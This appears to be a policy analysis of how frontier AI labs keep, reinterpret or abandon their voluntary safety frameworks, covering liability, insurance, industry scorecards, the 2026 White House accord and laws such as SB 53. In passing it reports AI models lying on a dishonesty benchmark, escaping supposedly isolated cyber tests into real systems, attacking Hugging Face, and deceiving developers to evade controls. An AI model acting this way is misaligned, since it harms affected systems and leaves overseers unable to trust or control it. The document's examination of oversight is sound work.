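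Outsiders have an even harder time challenging the lab. Thomas points out that much of what they would need, including training methods and safety evaluations, is proprietary or exists only as insiders' practical knowledge. Anthropic's answer in its 2026 policy was to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and Karnofsky hopes that readers will compare these reports across companies and pressure the weaker ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomed the reports but observed that readers must still largely trust the company. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances.

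Outsiders could see more by the end of 2026, after OpenAI brought in embedded assessors. In the two-lab game, raising the chance of discovering a defection from one in ten to one in two lowers the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.83 to 0.5. Better detection helps only if someone responds to what the assessors find.

Self-assessment is a much bigger problem when nobody has the power to correct it. A public authority can hold that power even where a company still judges itself. *The Voluntary Brake*, a 2026 newsletter essay, gives the example of American carmakers, which certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards. The federal road-safety regulator can investigate defects and compel a recall, so a manufacturer that judges its cars too generously risks being forced to recall them.

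### Lawsuits as a penalty

A lab that breaks a public promise may suffer even if no regulator can fine it. Williams and Freund argue that under Anthropic's old pause commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought intense scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, though they thought it unlikely that Anthropic would have paused. The threat of backlash is also weaker against a company that changes its promise openly and gives reasons, since some observers will find the reasons persuasive, as Williams and Freund largely did.

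Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, is a more formal threat. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI. A lab that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent that harm, and legislators do not have to specify every safeguard in advance. Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators could do more.

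Existing law makes the threat weaker than it could be. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that victims generally have to prove that the lab was negligent, and that courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Strict liability, under which a lab pays for harm whether or not it was careless, would remove the need to prove negligence, but courts or legislatures would have to adopt it. California's recent law, SB 53, does little to help. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, it does not focus on making companies liable for harm.

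A company also cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when its assets would not cover the damages. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company, which would then have no financial reason to care whether the system killed more. Noema's remedy is punitive damages, which in one version courts would add to the award for a smaller accident that nearly became a catastrophe, while the company could still pay. Thomas objects that legislators or judges would first have to define a near miss, and that the law would struggle to keep up with the technology.

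How many labs are judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. Trout used a $20 billion claim as a test because that is about the most private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could plainly pay. Many smaller start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases in mid-2025, since their survival would have depended on whether investors put in more money or pulled out. Both have grown quickly since. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to the $730 billion that Gallagher reported a year later, so a $20 billion judgment now looks easier to survive. A disaster on Noema's scale would still far exceed what either company could pay.

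In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout treated insolvency as the main problem, and was surprised to reach a different conclusion in the 2025 article. There, Trout asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout guesses that they would not, because they believe the race will decide something much larger. This is an intuition about two people, but if it is right, even a company able to pay every claim might take the risk.

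Compensation also comes too late for some harms. Thomas stresses that the worst outcomes the labs warn about may be irreversible. The threat of a lawsuit can still deter a company, but only if its managers take a remote and unfamiliar danger seriously when they decide whether to launch.

### What insurers have managed in other industries

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it might police a lab more strictly than the lab polices itself. It can inspect labs, charge careless ones more, insist on particular safeguards or refuse cover. But insurance also makes accidents cheaper for the lab, which may make the lab less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only when the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect.

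Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to make cover available. The act caps an operator's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains. Insurers formed a pool that inspects each site and charges more where it finds greater risk. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

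Yet Three Mile Island happened while the pool was already insuring operators. Afterwards the industry set up its own inspection body and a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. Operators must belong to the inspection body to buy the mutual's cover, and the inspectors' findings affect their premiums. The federal regulator reinforces both with its power to revoke a plant's licence. Thomas reads the history as evidence that insurance works best alongside government regulation. He also notes that the private pool offers policies of only $500 million, less than the insurance on a single airliner.

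Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI, since the danger changes quickly and clients keep their data secret. Trout finds that insurers have priced the overall risk fairly well. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out about 32% of what they collected in premiums. But an insurer can make a profit without making anyone safer, partly by excluding the worst cases from its policies. According to Thomas, insurers took decades to reduce their clients' cyber risk, and did so largely by getting companies to adopt familiar precautions such as prompt software updates. A frontier lab facing a new kind of danger may have no familiar precautions to adopt.

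The existing insurance market would do little to discipline labs in any case. Trout reports that ordinary policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payment for any single claim. New AI insurance products mostly cover small and medium accidents. Insurers have also failed to recognise dangers. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

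Trout proposes a law requiring the leading AI developers to carry insurance against specified catastrophes, preferably through a mutual that they own together. A lab could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has a professional interest in the idea, but acknowledges that such a market is unlikely to develop on its own. Insurance may be a good way to enforce safety rules, but it depends on a legislature acting first.

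### Self-written rules as drafts for laws

Defenders of safety frameworks can accept most of this and still think the frameworks worthwhile. Karnofsky, who helped develop the original idea with METR in 2023, says its purposes included getting companies to work harder on safeguards and trying out practices that governments could later require. He says a unilateral pause was never a main goal. On this view, a rule can succeed even if the company eventually abandons it, provided lawmakers have made it binding on everyone by then.

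There is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Anthropic says such policies informed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Legislators find it easier to require what companies already do, because nobody can claim it is impossible. The frameworks also gave them a working example when few people outside the labs knew what a test for dangerous capabilities should look like.

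The weakness of the defence is that lawmakers have copied the less demanding parts of companies' rules. Karnofsky acknowledges that they have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. If lawmakers mainly adopt what companies already do, and companies avoid whatever would put them behind competitors, companies will never test the most demanding rules, so those rules will never be ready for lawmakers to copy.

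Karnofsky also argues that a rigid promise can be bad for safety. A company that commits too early may spend its effort on the wrong safeguard or satisfy the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. Williams and Freund add that it is better for a company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. These are good reasons to let a company revise its rules, but they do not explain why it alone should decide when a revision is justified, particularly if the pressure Karnofsky describes is strongest at that point.

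The critics' argument applies only to rules that are burdensome to keep, so it gives no reason to expect a lab to abandon easy ones. It also does not show that officials would do better. *The Voluntary Brake* concedes that outside reviewers may not yet be competent enough to hold full power to stop a release, and that weak oversight can produce safety only on paper. There is less disagreement on the main point than the debate suggests. Karnofsky thinks that neither the old Anthropic policy nor the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis, and he agrees with the critics that governments cannot leave the matter to the companies.

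## What the companies did when their own rules became costly

Since August 2025, four leading labs have each faced a case in which one of their own safety rules, at least as critics read it, stood in the way of a product or plan. OpenAI and Google relied on narrow readings of their rules, xAI exempted a model, and Anthropic rewrote its policy. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, gives the fullest account of the OpenAI, Google and xAI cases. The group looks for broken commitments, so its cases illustrate how labs avoid following a rule but can't be used to estimate how often they follow one.

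### Narrow readings at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. The dispute over the model concerned safeguards against misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

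OpenAI argued in its defence that these safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, but it said that it had no robust way to measure that ability. On that reading, a model could have the ability without triggering the safeguards, because OpenAI could not reliably detect it. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the problem in its own report, which allowed critics to challenge it. But it interpreted the rule when it already had a model ready to launch.

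Google's case is less clear. Its framework commits it to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends more computation on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

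A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, and that users therefore had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it, since the same model can score much higher when it thinks for longer. Google's first answer was weak in either case, because the rule as written applies to an increase in performance whether or not the underlying model has changed. Google may still have kept its promise, since it promised to evaluate and says it did, but outsiders could not tell without published results.

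### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's first framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. The company published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline, and included a numerical limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true when a prompt pushes it to lie. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

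One argument for such an exemption is that MASK mostly tests what a model tells people, while a programmer may care more about whether the code runs. Gallagher answers that coding models often act on a user's computer with little supervision, so a dishonest one is arguably more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot. Either way, xAI had finished its framework only a week earlier and could have written the exemption into it.

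The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI's staff may have worked to meet the limit, or xAI may have chosen one that its main models could meet easily. A limit that lets a model lie in almost half of the test's cases is undemanding, so the framework would have been weak even if xAI had never made an exception.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's history is longer and better documented, partly because it keeps a public record of its changes. In the original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund note that the commitment also covered deployment. In its *Responsible Scaling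 Policy* (2024), Anthropic again called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The changelog in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions in under three years, five of them from 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with a pause if safeguards fall behind |
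| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between full evaluations; general requirements in place of some fixed test methods |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for state weapons programmes and AI research; no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower protection against theft by employees |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | End of the unilateral pause; new public goals and Risk Reports |
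| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; explicit freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; notice of every redaction |

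Several of these changes made the policy stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, gained a say over who reviews Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic now tells readers where it has removed something. Other changes loosened a requirement around the time Anthropic had to meet it.

The first example, a small one, is from October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own policy and published four shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had changed some test tasks without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. And in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of this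 had made its models noticeably less safe, which is believable, and few companies publish such a list. But it resolved the first problem by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, and the last by dropping the fixed margin. Its reasons were that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. Both reasons may be correct, but in both cases Anthropic itself changed the target it had missed.

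The second example came in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard had covered threats from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

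By early 2026 Anthropic was also struggling to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. On 10 February it announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the one for automating AI research, but it admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The assessments had become more subjective than it would have liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic met most of that requirement anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised a few months earlier.

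Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, giving three reasons. The thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others that a danger had arrived. Politicians had turned from safety towards competitiveness and growth. And no single company could meet the requirements at the higher levels. For the last reason, Anthropic cited the RAND research institute, which had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

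In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment to pause in anticipation of a problem it had not yet faced. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports.

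Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, with good evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research), it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, where a delay would set Anthropic back the most. In that case the company may go ahead. If it relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

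OpenAI had made a similar allowance earlier. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do not let OpenAI simply match the least careful lab, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

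People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. The company always reserved the right to revise its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and it warned in earlier versions that it might weaken key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On one view, the company therefore used a procedure it had announced. A critical blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitments broken, and that some now think no lab's safety promises are worth anything. The disagreement is partly about whether a promise should tell people what a company intends or give them something to rely on. If readers took the pause commitment as a forecast of Anthropic's intentions, the company has told them honestly that those intentions changed. But people who joined or supported the company because of that commitment relied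 on something Anthropic could withdraw without advance notice. The policy only requires the company to publish an amended text by the day it takes effect.

### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic soon revised the new policy's threshold for AI research twice, each time excluding a reading under which it might have reached the threshold sooner. Version 3.0 had set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1 Anthropic explained that AI capabilities themselves had to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic was trying to capture the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems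 at an increasing rate, and it admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the sale of its shares to the public. Someone who suspected the company of moving the threshold to avoid meeting it would not have predicted this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this, since the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling.

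Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark results describe existing models, so a company that waits for them to confirm an acceleration will react late. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before.

An expectation is also much harder for an outsider to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models, or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the company's overall progress. Three months earlier, in its August risk report,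 Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR thought that section of the report understated the trend.

The declaration obliges Anthropic to do less than a reader of the 2023 policy might expect. The company plans to keep detailed logs of its AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough tests of its models' goals. The tougher measures are only recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Even the duty to obtain an outside review is open to argument, because it applies when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic has said that its newest released model is not highly capable.

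Karnofsky had described how the old policy created pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. This is only one case, and stronger evidence or the legal risks of a share sale could also explain the announcement. If Karnofsky's explanation is right, a company that writes its own rules will report its own dangers more honestly when less depends on what it reports.

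### Scores for the whole industry

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, so studies that apply the same questions to many companies are useful. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 pledges, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own words. For each indicator, a company got one point only if they found enough public evidence from the company itself, up to the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised.

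OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 53%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

These numbers measure what companies disclosed, which can differ a lot from what they did. The researchers acknowledge that a company could have kept a promise without publishing any evidence, and that only the pledge on public reporting required publication. The gap is probably widest for weight security, because a company has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret from thieves. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The yes-or-no scoring does not distinguish a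 token effort from a serious one.

A high score is also weak evidence that a company will keep a costly promise. Many of the indicators cover things that a large technology company would probably do anyway, such as reporting a model's limitations, offering rewards for finding bugs, or supporting education about AI. None measures whether the company held back a profitable product. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to show whether they changed anything because of it. The study is better evidence on whether outsiders can check a pledge. For almost half of the promises, the researchers searched public documents carefully and could not confirm that the company had kept its word.

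The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All nine did worst on existential safety, which concerns whether they could keep control of a much more capable system.

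The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near a dangerous threshold. They called this "moving the goalposts". This finding is more direct evidence of how stable company rules are than the grades are, because readers can check it by comparing the old and new texts. Anthropic's texts support the finding, and OpenAI's clause on rivals is a smaller change in the same direction.

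The grades depend more on the reviewers' views. Several reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, have long warned about advanced AI, and a less worried panel might have graded more generously. The institute worked mostly from public documents. It also surveyed the companies, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, so some low marks may reflect missing information as well as poor practice. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their weights and leave customers to add suitable safeguards. It also argued that outsiders can examine open models. This does help scrutiny, but a company cannot add safeguards to a copy that someone else already controls.

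The two rankings put different companies first because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of keeping particular promises, so a company could score well by promising little. The institute's reviewers judged whether a company's practices were good enough.

### Restraint without a binding rule

The same companies have also made sacrifices that no rule clearly required. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for AI developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).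 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed training.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer absurdly small. He assumed for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

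Even so, these decisions suggest that competition does not always defeat caution. In February Anthropic had justified its new policy by arguing that it could not risk pausing alone, but by November it was holding back releases on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff and its competitors copy it to keep up. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures, but the mechanism is credible because labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

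No rule required Anthropic to show this restraint. Since April the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when its commitments do not require it, and the company writes in the current version that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment. The executives who started the pause can end it, and they can decide for themselves when safety has caught up. Amodei evidently does not think this is enough, since the essay proposes legislation with speed limits and mandatory evaluators for everyone.

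Companies have published unfavourable findings, too. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic released an account of four cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated but led to unauthorised activity against real systems (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny*). OpenAI placed its model Astra at the Critical level, which brought its strictest safeguards into force, although it could have tried to argue that the evidence was inconclusive. With GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, OpenAI chose the reading that required less.

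Anthropic also reports on the public goals that replaced some of its firmer commitments. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find jailbreaks in its defences against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme combined. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. This work is useful and suggests that a non-binding target can motivate a company. But it is a different kind of evidence from a delayed launch, because stronger defences also make a product easier to release. Anthropic also chose the goal itself, thought it could probably reach it, and assessed its own result.

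### How far the cases support the critics

The critics' best-supported claim is that a lab judges for itself whether its rule applies. OpenAI decided what its framework meant, xAI decided which models its limit covered, Google decided that its old tests were sufficient, and Anthropic decided that it had met its research threshold. Anthropic's decision went against its apparent interest, so labs do not always judge in their own favour, but outsiders still depend on the company's judgement.

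The record supports the claim about information less consistently. Critics without inside access caught OpenAI and xAI by comparing a clear published rule with a routinely published result. But the important test results were missing in Google's case, and the forecasts were missing in Anthropic's. A lab could therefore avoid xAI's embarrassment by writing vaguer rules or publishing less, unless a law prevented it.

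None of the cases directly measures what a lab loses by keeping a rule that its competitors don't follow. Anthropic's leaders plainly believed that a unilateral pause would hurt the company, and they dropped their original commitment without testing that belief. The pause they began in autumn 2026 may provide better evidence. If Anthropic loses many customers or researchers to labs that did not pause, the critics will have a strong example, and if it does not, the case for dropping the original commitment will look weaker.

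There is also little evidence that anyone suffered much for breaking a rule. Gallagher, writing in spring 2026, reports no penalty in any of the cases. Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex both reached the market. Criticism may have had effects that outsiders cannot see, such as arguments inside the companies or researchers turning down jobs.

The critics conclude that companies back out of a rule when it is hardest to keep. Anthropic's pause commitment fits this best, though even there the company backed out openly, before a model had crossed the line, and kept the manageable parts of its policy. The OpenAI and Google cases are weaker evidence because each company has a reading of its rule under which it did nothing wrong. xAI made the plainest exception to a clear rule, but it did so for a fast coding model rather than a flagship product, even though the stakes were fairly modest.

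## Turning published commitments into legal duties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a public promise that no law enforces. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

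The text runs to about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
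3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Each company will therefore be judged against its own intentions until the signatories agree on common standards, which they have promised to meet regularly to discuss.

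The September text contained no deadlines. On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies accepted five. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company promised only that it "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

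The dates do make the accord easier to check. In January anyone can ask whether all six companies have hired an auditor. The auditor's findings will be harder to check, because the accord sends them to the company's own board. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord itself says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

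### SB 53 step by step

Critics can use a published safety rule to judge a company's conduct, but a company can publish nothing, write a vague rule, or break the rule and put up with the criticism. A law can make these choices harder by requiring a company to have a framework, follow it, report serious incidents and tell the truth about its risks. California's SB 53 does all four to some degree. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The details below come from the law's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

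The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe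 the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the use of models inside the company. The law does not specify where a company must set a threshold or what it must do when a model crosses one.

By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. It must do this every three months unless it chooses another "reasonable schedule". These summaries may be the only official record of a powerful model that the company has not released.

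Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

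It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the duty to report would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI. Even if OpenAI did file a report, the public might not learn of it, because these reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the office will produce an annual summary with anonymised figures.

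The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from misrepresenting how well they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the fine of up to $1 million per violation.

### What New York and the EU do differently

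New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that made it more like the California law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York cannot enforce it until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law, which requires audits.

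The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must find another way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is hurt, so the Code would be more likely than SB 53 to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

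The Code also requires companies to explain more than SB 53 does. METR (2025) based a template framework mainly on the Code's safety chapter. The template has sections on how the company decides that a risk is acceptable and when it expects its models to reach higher risk tiers. SB 53 lists neither subject. A forecast would help a regulator prepare for a dangerous capability instead of learning about it from a launch report.

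### Enforcement so far

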